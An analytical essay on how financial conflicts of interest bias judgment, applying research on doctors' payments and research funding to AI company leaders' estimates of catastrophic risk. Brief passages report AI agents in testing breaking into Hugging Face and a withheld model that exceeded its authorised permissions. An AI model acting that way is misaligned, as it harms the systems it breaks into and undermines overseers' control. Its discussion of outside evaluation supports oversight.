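Li and colleagues found that prescriptions for branded statins fell while those for generics stayed level, so doctors seem to have prescribed fewer statins overall. Statins help people at high risk of heart disease most, so if only healthier people had stopped receiving them, the patients still taking them should have been sicker on average. Li and colleagues found that these patients weren't sicker, and conclude that they can't rule out that some people went without a drug that would have helped them. Chao and Larkin also saw no matching rise in generics, although some drug classes in their study, such as sleeping pills and antacids, have substitutes that patients can buy without a prescription.

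The prescriptions that doctors stopped writing after the law seem to have come more from persuasion than from information. If doctors had mainly lost information, they should have cut back most on the newest drugs, which they knew least about. But Chao and Larkin found that the law affected new drugs less than older ones, and Li and her colleagues got almost the same result when they left new drugs out. Defenders of the payments say that sales visits keep doctors informed, and there is some evidence for this. UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts* mentions a study in which news of a new drug's harmful side effects spread faster among doctors with industry ties. Whether patients' health improved or worsened is still unknown, and it matters more than the number of prescriptions.

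### Nurse practitioners and physician assistants

Pham-Kanter also predicted in 2014 that companies would turn to prescribers whom the act did not cover. Since 2021, companies have had to report payments to nurse practitioners, physician assistants and some other non-doctors who can prescribe. Nadeem, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications*, tested whether the new requirement changed what these clinicians prescribed to patients on Medicare, the American insurance programme for older people. They compared about 440,000 of these clinicians with about 812,000 doctors, whose payments were public throughout.

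The generic share of the newly covered clinicians' prescriptions rose by 0.23 percentage points relative to doctors', which Nadeem and colleagues call "likely clinically insignificant". Without adjustment, the share rose from 85.00% to 87.27% among the newly covered clinicians and from 82.68% to 85.26% among doctors, so the newly covered group fell behind by 0.31 points. The signs differ because the 0.23-point estimate adjusts for slightly different trends in the two groups before 2021. An effect this small, which reverses with a reasonable change of method, is best treated as zero.

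The law had less to change in this case because about 53% of the newly covered clinicians received payments, averaging $502 a year, compared with 74% of doctors, averaging $2,697, and most prescriptions were already for generics. The study also measured the share of prescriptions that were generic, which could stay the same if a clinician wrote fewer prescriptions of every kind, as doctors in Massachusetts apparently did. And Nadeem and colleagues measured only the average effect, while the effect Li found came almost entirely from the heaviest spenders. Still, theirs is the largest of these studies and the only one to cover prescribing nationwide, and it gives no reason to expect much from extending disclosure further.

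### Doctors who kept the money

In the dots experiment, fewer advisors accepted a conflict of interest when they knew the recipient would learn of it. The laws seem to have similarly led doctors to accept fewer lunches. This deterrence works before anyone reads the disclosures, so it doesn't depend on patients discounting their doctors' advice, which is how people usually expect disclosure to help.

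Disclosure doesn't deter doctors who decide that the money is worth the embarrassment. UCLA Anderson Review, whose figures appear to come from an earlier version of Chao and Larkin's study, reports that the doctors who received the most payments after the Massachusetts law showed no significant change in prescribing. According to Chen, companies will pay such doctors more to keep them. If so, disclosure would reduce the number of conflicted doctors but concentrate the money on those most useful to the companies.

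Li's heaviest spenders fit this picture less well. They cut branded statins by about 15%, yet after the act they received an average of $3,730 from drug companies, compared with $1,502 for the other doctors. Li and colleagues could not see individual payments from before the act, so these doctors may have been receiving much more before then. But some may also have kept taking the payments and prescribed more cautiously because they knew others might look. That would agree with Sah's finding that disclosure made real doctors' advice less biased.

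The insurance claims in these studies record which drug a patient collected but not what the doctor said about it, so they can't show whether doctors who kept their consulting fees praised the company's drug more warmly once payments became public. The advisors in the coin-jar experiment gave more biased advice when they had to disclose. Chao and Larkin suggest that banning payments outright may be necessary for doctors who don't respond to disclosure, and Mitchell and colleagues want the medical profession to call for an end to payments.

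## Financial interest in AI research and AI companies: the direct evidence

No study has measured whether money has biased an AI company leader's estimate of catastrophic risk, meaning the chance that AI causes harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction. Researchers could test whether payments changed doctors' prescribing because they had records of both, but nobody has equivalent records for the founders of AI companies. When a founder decides that a new system is safe enough to release, there is no agreed estimate of the risk to compare with the founder's own, and no way to find out what the founder would have thought without owning shares.

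The evidence from the technology industry is therefore less direct. Researchers have counted companies' ties to the scientists who study their products. A stock market listing and a lawsuit have also revealed what some founders own and what one of them wrote privately about money.

### Undeclared ties in research on social media

The more careful of two recent counts covers social media research, but three of the four companies it examines (Google, Meta and Microsoft) also develop AI. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) collected 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and their sister journals. They searched public records for years in which any of the 1,210 authors had worked for one of these three companies or X, taken its funding, or written a paper with one of its employees. They counted a paper as having an industry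 tie if at least one author had such a link within the journal's disclosure period of three to five years.

| Evidence of a tie to one of the companies | Share of the 295 papers |
|---|---|
| An author works for a company | 8% |
| The competing-interests statement declares a tie | 13% |
| A tie appears anywhere in the paper | 20% |
| A tie appears in the paper or in public records | 49% |

The authors of 227 papers declared that they had no competing interests, and 42% of those papers had a tie.

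These figures are good evidence that disclosure in this field is unreliable, but "half of the papers" overstates the problem. The most common tie, ahead of funding, was writing a paper with a company's employee, which many scientists would not consider a conflict of interest. A paper also counts as having a tie if just one author has one. Only 21% of authors did, but if each paper had three authors picked at random from such a group, about half of the papers would include at least one author with a tie.

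The method also misses ties. The researchers compared the funding that journal editors listed on their public CVs with public records. Only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor appeared in the records. Shares, consulting fees and unrestricted gifts, the interests most like an AI founder's, usually leave no public record either.

The ties were concentrated among prominent scientists. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration, and authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had a tie. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot tell whether companies seek out scientists who are already successful or access to company data helps scientists succeed.

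Prominent scientists also edit and review other people's papers. About a third of the papers that had an academic editor went to one with a recent tie, and none of the published papers disclosed the editor's tie. Editors with ties sometimes handled papers by their own recent co-authors, but the researchers found no cases of this among editors without ties. Of the 82 reviewers who agreed to be named, 30% had recent ties. From this the researchers estimate that about 80% of the papers had a tie among their authors, editors or reviewers. This is their weakest figure, because it assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 named ones.

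The subjects of the papers are more informative about influence. The researchers sorted the papers into five groups by the sources they cited in common. If companies had no preference between subjects, about half of the papers in each group should have had ties, and this was roughly true of the groups on mental health, political behaviour and social networks. Ties were more common than expected among papers on how people share misinformation, many of which were experiments with false headlines. Ties were less common than expected among papers on the dynamics of the platforms, which are more likely to reveal harm from a company's product.

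As with the tobacco companies' research council, a body of research can lean this way even if every experiment in it is sound. But the social media companies may simply have supported people who were already interested in headlines, and the researchers did not check whether papers with ties reached conclusions that suited the companies. They have not released their data, which would identify individual scientists, so others would struggle to check their work.

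### Who pays for AI papers

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) used the acknowledgements in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences to identify who funded each one. Companies funded about 4% of the papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022, the last year in the data. These figures are minimums, since a paper with no funder in its acknowledgements counts as unfunded even if a company's own staff wrote it.

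| Funder named in the paper | Papers | Median citations | h5-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 570 |
| Public body or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 893 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 380 |

The researchers report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding. The comparison is unfair because they divided each group's h5-index by its number of papers, which sets a different citation threshold for each group. An h5-index of 570 means that 570 papers had at least 570 citations each, so a company-funded paper needed 570 citations to count as high-impact, while a publicly funded one needed 893. The medians are a better guide. The typical company-funded paper had about twice as many citations as the typical publicly funded one.

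The paper's full title also calls company-funded research more insular, meaning that it cites work with the same kind of funding more than expected. The excess was about 2 percentage points, but publicly funded and unfunded papers had a stronger tendency to cite their own category.

More citations mean more influence, but not necessarily bias. Companies pay for expensive work, hire well-known researchers and release software that other people then have to cite, such as Meta's PyTorch. Gnewuch and Ruas cite earlier research that is more relevant to judgments of risk, which found that 59% of papers on the ethical and social implications of AI in leading AI journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company.

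Barnes and Bero recorded what each review of passive smoking concluded. Neither of these studies did the same for technology research, so they show that company money is common and often undeclared, but not that it changed researchers' conclusions.

### A maths benchmark with an unnamed sponsor

The history of FrontierMath shows in more detail how a disclosure can go wrong. FrontierMath is a benchmark, a set of test problems for comparing AI models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, announced it in November 2024. The problems were new and unpublished, so that they could not have appeared in any model's training data, and existing models solved less than 2% of them. In December OpenAI demonstrated a new model, o3, that solved just over 25%, according to Fortune (2025).

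OpenAI had paid for the FrontierMath benchmark. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the first four versions of Epoch's paper did not mention the funding, and that the public learned of it only on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced o3. Many of the people who had worked on the problems had not known about it either.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirms that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the problems and solutions. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly, asked for it before the November announcement, and received it in time for the o3 announcement. The contract did not prevent Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and Epoch accepted that it should have done so more systematically.

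Epoch's first disclosure, in December, named the sponsor but omitted who owned the problems and who could see the answers, which mattered more for interpreting o3's score. Enstrom and Kabat's *BMJ* declaration of tobacco funding had a similar gap.

None of these accounts shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers or that Epoch favoured its sponsor. The case is strong evidence of late and incomplete disclosure, but no evidence of a biased result. Epoch's remedy was better than a fuller declaration because, like the rechecked readings in Gujarat, it lets someone verify the result. Epoch began preparing 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, so that it could test any company's model on answers no developer had seen. But OpenAI would still own those problems, and Epoch would still need OpenAI's written permission to share the commissioned questions and answers with anyone else.

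### What the founders own

On 19 November 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier AI company to list its shares on a stock exchange. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the company sold shares at $83 each, and that they opened at $111.50 on the first day and then fell to around $99. The seven co-founders together own about 10% of the company.

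Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds about 240.6 million shares, according to Mint's *IPO*. They were worth about $20 billion at $83 a share, and they lost about $3 billion on paper in a few hours when the price fell from $111.50 to $99. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, an account of the filing that the company had to publish before listing, reports that Anthropic regularly makes judgment calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. Both the size of Amodei's stake and the founders' discretion over such decisions would score very high on Thompson's scale.

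Each of Anthropic's founders has pledged 80% of their shares to philanthropy, according to Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut*. Lichtenberg (2026) valued each founder's holding before the listing in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. If Amodei keeps his pledge, he will be left with about $4 billion at the offer price.

The pledge reduces his personal stake but may not reduce the bias as much. A founder who intends to spend $16 billion on causes he believes in has an admirable reason to want the shares to rise. If Moore and colleagues are right that loyalty shifts beliefs more than pay does, a charitable stake might bias a founder at least as much as a selfish one, although nobody has tested this.

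Employees have a financial stake too. Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, reports that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day. Those who sold the full 10% still held 90% of their shares, so they stood to gain or lose from later price changes. Some of them presumably test the models for danger.

Anthropic has also given the power to elect most of its board to a trust whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. But the founders jointly control a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the filing, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

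### What Anthropic told investors about the danger

Anthropic's IPO filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Although such a warning could lower the share price, it is probably weak evidence that money has not biased the company's leaders much. Jay Ritter, an expert on listings, told CBS that companies going public commonly list many risks. One reason to do so is that investors who lose money can complain about a danger the company left out.

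Mowshowitz reads the filing the opposite way. He thinks it mentions existential risk only briefly and downplays both the danger and the costs Anthropic would accept for safety. He has long argued that AI could kill everyone, so he was likely to find any company's warning too mild, but he read the document closely.

He also points out a conflict in the business plan. Anthropic intends to use its AI to build better AI (recursive self-improvement), and on his reading it claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it does. CBS reports that the same filing lists this process as a danger, because a flaw could pass from one model to the next and new models could arrive faster than the company can evaluate them. Anthropic's leaders therefore have to judge the danger of something they have told investors the company needs. This is an unusually clear conflict of interest, but it doesn't show whether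 their judgment is wrong.

### Brockman's journal

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI produced the closest thing to the tobacco and Vioxx files. Musk helped found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 and put $38 million into it. He accused Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, of turning it into a for-profit business without his knowledge. His lawyers obtained Brockman's private journal.

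In August 2017, while considering whether OpenAI should be a non-profit or a company, Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Local News Matters reports that he and his co-founder Ilya Sutskever had proposed a structure that would have given each of them 11% and Musk a bare majority, but OpenAI never adopted it. The Republic reports that Brockman also wrote that year, about switching to a for-profit, "Making the money for us sounds great and all". He testified in May 2026 that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

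The entry that did OpenAI the most damage concerns honesty. In September a fellow board member had told Musk that Brockman wanted to continue with the non-profit. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that two months later Brockman wrote that he could not say they were committed to it, and that if they became a for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie". Musk's lawyer took this as proof of knowingly false assurances. It could equally mean that Brockman did not want to give a false assurance and was reminding himself why.

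No court has decided between these readings. The jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI found after two hours that he had sued too late, and did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict (OPB, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*).

The journal has the same weakness as the Merck documents, because the other side's lawyers chose the extracts. Musk also had an interest of his own, since he owns a rival AI company. But Brockman wrote the lines privately and at the time of the events, which makes them better evidence than anything he has said in public. They show that he thought about personal wealth when deciding how to organise OpenAI. They contain nothing about how dangerous he thought AI was, so they are evidence of a motive but not of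 a biased estimate of risk.

### Decisions that favoured the business, and one that did not

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy for handling dangerous models. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A respectable argument for this change is that the world may be no safer if a careful company stops while careless ones carry on. That argument is also convenient for a company that was raising money, and it is a much better justification than the minimal one that Gneezy's advisors needed.

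OpenAI, by contrast, shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that it had planned to release in October, according to a September Reuters report citing the *Wall Street Journal*. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what OpenAI had authorised it to do. Giving up a release costs money, so the leaders' financial stakes evidently do not settle every decision. But releasing a model that exceeds its permissions can also cost money, through lawsuits and lost customers, so a purely selfish company might have made the same choice.

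A few decisions like these can't show how much money matters. We would need to know what leaders with no shares would have done with the same test results, and there is no comparison group like the one Li's team found in Massachusetts and Vermont.

In September, Anthropic estimated that its AI model, Claude, "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models to make the ratings behind this estimate. A high figure could impress investors but could also alarm regulators, so even a reader who knows all about the company's interests can't tell whether to adjust the figure up or down. In the coin-jar experiment, by contrast, recipients knew that a conflicted advisor wanted them to guess too high.

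### Two founders on their own incentives

Chris Olah, another of Anthropic's co-founders, spoke at the Vatican on 25 May 2026, when Pope Leo XIV presented a letter to the Church about AI. In his speech, published as *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026), he said that every frontier AI company, including his own, works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. He named the pressure to stay commercially viable and at the front of research, geopolitical pressure, pride and ambition. However sincere the people in these companies are, he said, "we will always be influenced by those incentives".

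This is a more accurate disclosure than most doctors make, because Olah describes how incentives influence even a sincere person. He also rightly concluded that people outside the companies should watch and criticise them.

However, Olah did not mention his shares. He held about 242.9 million, by Mint's figures, worth about $14 billion at Lichtenberg's valuation. A listener who heard only about commercial pressure could have taken him for a salaried scientist describing his employer's difficulties. He also gave no hint of how the incentives might have affected what he was saying. The three questions he put to the Church concerned the global poor, human flourishing and the nature of AI models, not whether the companies should build more powerful systems at all. The occasion alone may explain this omission, but a listener who wanted to allow for his stake would have had to notice it unaided.

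Nobody measured how Olah's audience reacted. An admission as graceful as his could easily have raised their trust in him, as the surgeon's did in Sah's experiment.

On the day of the listing, by contrast, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary to have confidence" that its systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he added. The promise covers deliberate compromise, in which leaders release a model for the money, knowing it is unsafe. It gives little protection against self-serving bias, because Amodei's own confidence decides when to go ahead, and owning 240 million shares could make him confident too soon even if he keeps his promise.

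Olah's account of incentives fits the experiments better than Amodei's promise does. The students in the lawsuit experiment, the auditors and the company valuers were all influenced without noticing it. But Amodei has also called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, which suggests he doesn't completely trust his own judgment.

### Comparing insiders with outsiders

To look for bias, one could survey AI researchers and compare the risk estimates of company employees and academics. A gap would be hard to interpret, for the same reason as the gap among reviewers of passive smoking. Suppose 50 of 100 researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the other 50 put it at 2%. AI companies hire 50 of the 100, but only ten of those hired are from the worried group, because worried researchers are reluctant to join. The average estimate would be 5.6% inside the companies and 16.4% outside,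 although no one had changed their mind.

Selection could also work the other way. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after disagreeing with its executives about how AI should be built, and that history probably attracts people who worry about AI more than most. Anthropic's staff could then give higher risk estimates than academics even if owning shares had lowered every employee's estimate.

Surveying the same researchers before they join a company, while they hold its shares, and after they have left and sold them would help show whether their estimates change with their financial interest. They would also learn a good deal about AI in the meantime, so the survey would need a comparison group of similar researchers who followed the field over the same years without owning any shares.

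## What the evidence implies for AI leaders' judgments of risk and of the need to act

Nobody has run a survey like that, so any conclusion about AI leaders depends on how closely their situation resembles the situations researchers have studied. Leaders make two separate judgments: how large the catastrophic risk is, and what their company should do about it. The company could keep building, pause, or take a drastic step alone, such as shutting down or racing to build a superhuman AI before a rival does. A leader could be right about the size of the risk and still be biased about what to do.

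### How leaders compare with the people in the studies

The bias of Gneezy's advisors disappeared when the experimenters left them no way to justify it. AI leaders have plenty of room to justify a biased judgment of risk because, as Häggström (2025) points out in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, nobody has reliable estimates of the probability that a new model will cause a catastrophe. He also reports that in 2023 Dario Amodei put the risk from AI at between 10 and 25%. Someone who could honestly defend either end of that range can settle on the lower end without noticing that his shares influenced the choice.

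Leaders also get little feedback. Every trial ends in a verdict, yet Babcock and her colleagues doubted that lawyers learn to correct their bias. Years without a catastrophe are much weaker evidence than a verdict. If the chance of a catastrophe were 10% a year, five years would still pass without one 59% of the time.

Leaders can learn something from smaller incidents. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives this attack as one of two reasons he came to favour slowing down. But nobody can observe what would have happened if a company had paused, so leaders get even less feedback on their decisions than on their estimates of the risk.

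AI leaders' financial stakes are far larger than the sums in any experiment. No study shows how bias grows with the amount of money, so nobody can estimate a founder's bias from experiments that paid participants a few dollars.

A leader also has more to lose than any participant in these studies did, since he may die along with everyone else if he underestimates the risk. This is the best reason to expect AI leaders to judge more carefully than students and auditors, but it may reduce their bias less than one would hope. Debaters stayed biased even when they were paid ten times as much for accuracy, and a leader who already thinks his estimate is accurate will see no reason to correct it, however much he fears the outcome.

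Finally, experimenters assigned sides to people who had no earlier opinion. AI leaders chose their work, and some had strong views about the danger before they had a stake in the companies they now lead. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Shares in OpenAI can't explain that opinion, though money may have affected what he did about it later. The experiments therefore give good reason to expect some bias in AI leaders, but they are a poor guide to its size.

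### When the person who judges also decides

Disclosure can protect people only if they are free to refuse, as the arthritis patient is. In Häggström's example, taxi passengers can also refuse when their driver asks whether he should jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car.

When the head of an AI company decides whether to train or release a model, he acts on his own judgment. Disclosure can't work as designed, because no one else discounts that judgment before he acts on it. Even if everyone knows how many shares he owns, he will go ahead with the same confidence. He would have to do the discounting himself, and he would probably underestimate his own bias, as Moore's agents did.

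Disclosure could still reduce bias by persuading leaders to give up their financial conflicts, as it did with many advisors in the dots experiment. But those advisors gave up very little money, while a founder would give up billions.

AI leaders act as advisors when they testify to legislators about how to regulate AI, since the legislators make the decision and can allow for the leaders' interests. The research on disclosure applies fairly directly to that testimony, including its finding that people warned of a conflict of interest usually allow too little for it. The research doesn't apply to what a company does while no law restrains it.

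Most employees, directors and customers who object to a leader's decision can only resign, complain or buy from someone else. Häggström thinks the kind of individual consent doctors use can't work for a technology that affects everyone, because giving each person a veto would block almost any large project. He argues that companies would instead need collective consent, through elections in which well-informed voters treated AI risk as a central issue.

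### A worked example

Suppose the evidence leaves a 50% chance that the risk from a new model is acceptable. When the risk is acceptable, leaders say so 90% of the time, whether or not they have a financial conflict of interest. When it isn't, leaders without a conflict wrongly call it acceptable 10% of the time, and leaders with one do so 60% of the time. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

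Suppose there are 200 such models, 100 with an acceptable risk and 100 without. The leader with no stake approves 90 of the first group and 10 of the second, so 90% of the models he approves have an acceptable risk. The conflicted leader approves 90 and 60, so only 60% of the models he approves do. A listener who mistakes him for a neutral judge will be 90% confident in his approval when she should be 60% confident.

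The conflicted leader's warnings are more credible than his reassurances because they go against his interest. He warns about 10 of the 100 acceptable models and 40 of the 100 unacceptable ones, so his warnings are right 80% of the time.

That assumes warnings go against his interests. Suppose instead that alarm benefits him, because it makes his product look powerful or wins him favourable laws, and that he therefore warns about 60 of the acceptable models and 90 of the unacceptable ones. Only 60% of his warnings are then right, and his reassurances are more credible than his warnings.

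| Leader | Chance that a reassurance is right | Chance that a warning is right |
|---|---|---|
| No stake | 90% | 90% |
| Gains by playing the risk down | 60% | 80% |
| Gains by playing the risk up | 80% | 60% |
| Has a stake, but either direction is equally likely | 65% | 65% |

The last row describes someone who knows that a leader owns shares but not which way the shares influence him. She should give a little weight to whatever he says, and she can't tell which of his statements deserve more.

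The listener's beliefs matter only if she has some power over the decision. If the conflicted leader releases every model he approves, he releases 60 of the 100 unacceptable ones whether or not he discloses his shares, compared with 10 for the leader with no stake.

If a reviewer with no stake also had to approve each model, and her mistakes were unrelated to the leader's, 6 unacceptable models would get through instead of 60, but she would also wrongly hold back 9 acceptable ones. If she had the same bias as the leader, 36 unacceptable models would get through. If she saw only the evidence the company had selected, she might make the same mistakes as the leader, and the number could stay close to 60.

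Competition makes this worse, because it may take only one company to cause a catastrophe. Suppose five companies decide separately whether to take the same unacceptable step. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly approving it, the chance that at least one does is 41%, and if each has a 60% chance, that rises to 99%. So even leaders with no stake should be reluctant to take a drastic step alone when others with the same evidence have declined to.

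### Whether money makes leaders play the risk down or up

Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers called Amodei's September essay a marketing ploy before Anthropic's stock market listing, while others thought it didn't go nearly far enough.

The simplest expectation is that commercial interest leads companies to play down the risk, as tobacco companies did. Statements by several heads of large technology companies fit this. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and in 2023 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said he had never worried about the technology. Altman called AI a threat to human existence in 2015 but did not mention extinction in a long essay about AI's future in September 2024, though he may have changed his mind.

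Even a leader who admits the risk can understate it. *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, criticises Amodei for comparing AI to cars and aeroplanes in testimony to Congress. The comparison was a gentle way to describe a technology that he thought had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, since nobody would board an aeroplane with a 10% chance of crashing. However, Amodei made it while arguing that new models should have to pass safety tests, so he was still asking Congress to act on the risk.

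Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI companies exaggerate future harms to draw attention away from present ones such as discrimination and deepfakes, whereas tobacco companies cast doubt on present harms. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, which none of them observed. By September the president of the European Commission was repeating the companies' language about existential risk and praising their voluntary rules, and a few months later she pushed to weaken the act.

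The timing fits Kayser-Bril's theory, but it would also fit sincere warnings that politicians took seriously. He has no equivalent of the tobacco memos, and he thinks it unlikely that the executives secretly agreed on a plan. If alarm were a good strategy for the whole industry, Zuckerberg and Huang should have adopted it too.

Expressing alarm about AI may benefit some companies and not others, though. Amodei writes that Anthropic wants AI companies to compete on safety. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) says that many recruits chose the company because of a particular responsible practice. A reputation for worrying about AI evidently helps Anthropic hire, so Kayser-Bril's theory is more plausible for Anthropic than for Meta.

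AI companies could also profit from regulation. The economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* uses his argument to answer Donald Trump, who had asked when business leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincerely concerned but says all his proposals benefit Anthropic. Karpf thinks Amodei wants the government to require everyone to do the testing that Anthropic already does.

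The laws Anthropic has backed only partly fit this view. Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, reports that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply some provisions only to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. A company that wanted protection from newcomers would be unlikely to ask for a rule that exempts them, although some startups say the laws still burden them despite the exemptions.

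The warnings could instead be sincere. The blogger saanyaojha, in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, notes that Amodei was already making his arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead, so he can't have invented them to protect a lead. This is reasonable evidence against that motive, but a company in second place also has reason to want the leader slowed down. Altman's 2015 warning is stronger evidence of sincerity because he had no company to promote.

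### Racing while warning

A leader can sincerely warn about AI and still race to build it. The University of Chicago's public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), describes an economic model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which companies may keep racing even when the expected value of success has become negative. A catastrophe would hurt each company whether or not it took part, so each may still have reason to try to win.

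For example, suppose a leader values winning at 40 and a catastrophe at −100. If he and one rival both race, each is equally likely to win and the chance of catastrophe is 20%. He then expects 16 from winning (an 80% chance of no catastrophe, times half of 40) and −20 from catastrophe, a total of −4. If he drops out, his rival carries on and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 18%, so he expects −18. He would prefer that neither raced, which he values at 0, but he races because −4 is better than −18. He would also sincerely welcome a law that stopped both. The economists therefore warn against reading companies' calls for regulation purely as public-spirited restraint.

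His decision depends heavily on how much safer the world would be if he dropped out. If dropping out cut the chance of catastrophe to 3% instead of 18%, its expected value would be −3 and he should do it. Nobody can measure that chance, and he could justify staying in business with any estimate above 4%. He can admit a 20% risk in public, or even exaggerate it, and still be biased about whether he needs to build.

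Häggström thinks four things keep leaders building powerful AI despite the risk: the belief that someone else will build it anyway, the belief that humanity needs their company to build it first, confidence that they can handle the dangers, and ordinary commercial incentives. The first three are beliefs that justify continuing, and the fourth gives leaders a motive to accept them. He also recounts that OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, that the founders of Anthropic and later xAI distrusted OpenAI, and that each group responded by starting its own company.

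In Part 2 of his essay, Amodei calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The promise may be sincere, but to act on it he would have to change a belief that the company's value depends on.

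Amodei also hopes that Anthropic's good practices will push other companies to match them, and says this works better if Anthropic leads the industry. A leader who believes this sees commercial success as a means to safety and will seldom have to choose between the two. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and says that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

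Amodei has also changed his mind about slowing down. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, but by September 2026 he wanted the industry to slow down. This is some evidence that his conclusions can move against his interests. But he expects a coordinated slowdown to preserve commercial advantage, and the news site Infobae points out in *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) that the only step he committed Anthropic to taking alone was letting outsiders watch. Karpf observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the stock market listing.

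A bias in leaders' judgments of the need to build fits the public record better than the competing explanations do. It explains why leaders can give alarming estimates of risk and keep building, without assuming that they are lying. It remains a hypothesis, because leaders with no shares might also have concluded that they needed to build.

### Objections to discounting what leaders say

Amodei may be right that pausing would hand the lead to a dictatorship, even if he profits from believing it. People should check a leader's reasons where they can. His account of the Hugging Face attack cites an investigation published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, so readers can judge the account without trusting him. But when he says he is confident in his company's safeguards, he is asking people to rely on his judgment, and his financial stake is relevant to how much they should.

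Company insiders also know more than their critics. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model just before its release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Outsiders can't see whether a company monitors every internal use of its models. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages on its models' risks, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

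An insider's knowledge helps the listener only if bias doesn't cancel it out. In the worked example, the conflicted insider's reassurances were right 60% of the time. An outsider with no stake who was right only 70% of the time would be a better guide than those reassurances, though a worse one than the insider's warnings. Professional knowledge didn't protect the forensic psychologists or the auditors from bias. It would be better to give people without a stake the access that insiders have.

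Critics have interests too. Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell, Karpf has spent years criticizing technology executives' manifestos, and Kayser-Bril works for AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns about the present effects of automated decisions. Apollo Research argued for placing evaluators inside companies while it was preparing to do that work itself. Readers should discount what these critics say as well, and loyalty to a cause may bias them as much as money would.

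However, Thompson's scale also counts how much discretion a person has and how many people a mistake would harm. A critic can only try to persuade, while a company leader can release a model. If the critics are wrong and prevail, the result is a delay, which can be serious. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But unlike human extinction, a delay can end when the evidence improves.

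### Who picks, pays and checks the evaluators

The Gujarat experiment suggests asking, about any outside check, who picks the assessor, who pays her and who checks her work. Amodei proposes embedding evaluators from an outside organisation in the company, with access similar to an employee's. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess models during training.

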